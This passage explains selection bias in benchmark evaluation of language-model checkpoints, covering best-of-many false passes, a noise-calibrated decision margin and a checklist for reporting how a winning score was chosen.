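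A paired test checks only whether the winner really beats a particular rival, such as the version now in use. It doesn't change which candidate scored highest. The usual 5% level is too lenient if the team tests only the best of many candidates. If 20 new checkpoints are exactly as good as the current version and all the errors are independent, the best of them passes a one-sided test at the 5% level about a third of the time. Dividing the level by the number of candidates, which gives 0.25% here, keeps the risk of such a false pass below 5%, but more real improvements then fail the test.

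A fixed significance level ignores how often new versions are better. Hu and Tang derive the margin that gives the largest expected improvement from a single decision with independent noise:

margin = −μ × e²/s²

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects of the proposed changes, and e is the noise in the measured gain. If changes lower the score by 2 points on average and s = 3, the best margin is 2 points with e = 3 and half a point with e = 1.5. The formula considers one decision on fresh questions, which may be why calibrated margins didn't improve the final results of complete loops.

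### A reporting checklist

To judge a winning score, readers need to know how many candidates it was chosen from. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* simulates two teams that have equally good systems and test them on the same 500 questions. One team reports the best of three versions. The other team scores higher 76% of the time when it reports the best of ten, and 94% of the time when it reports the best of 50.

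A report of a benchmark score should therefore state:

- how many checkpoints, training seeds and recipes the team compared, including those it discarded, and over how many rounds
- the rule that picked the winner, the benchmarks it used, and whether the team fixed it in advance
- whether the published score comes from the selection runs, from new answers to the same questions, or from new questions
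- the number of questions, the number of answers averaged per question, and a standard error that doesn't treat repeated answers to one question as independent
- the raw score next to any corrected one, with the name of the correction and the values of e and s or m behind it
- for a claimed improvement, how many versions of the older model the team tried, and the paired difference between the two models
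- for a claim about a recipe, the average over several training seeds as well as the best run
- where to find the question-by-question marks of all the candidates, so that others can repeat the correction
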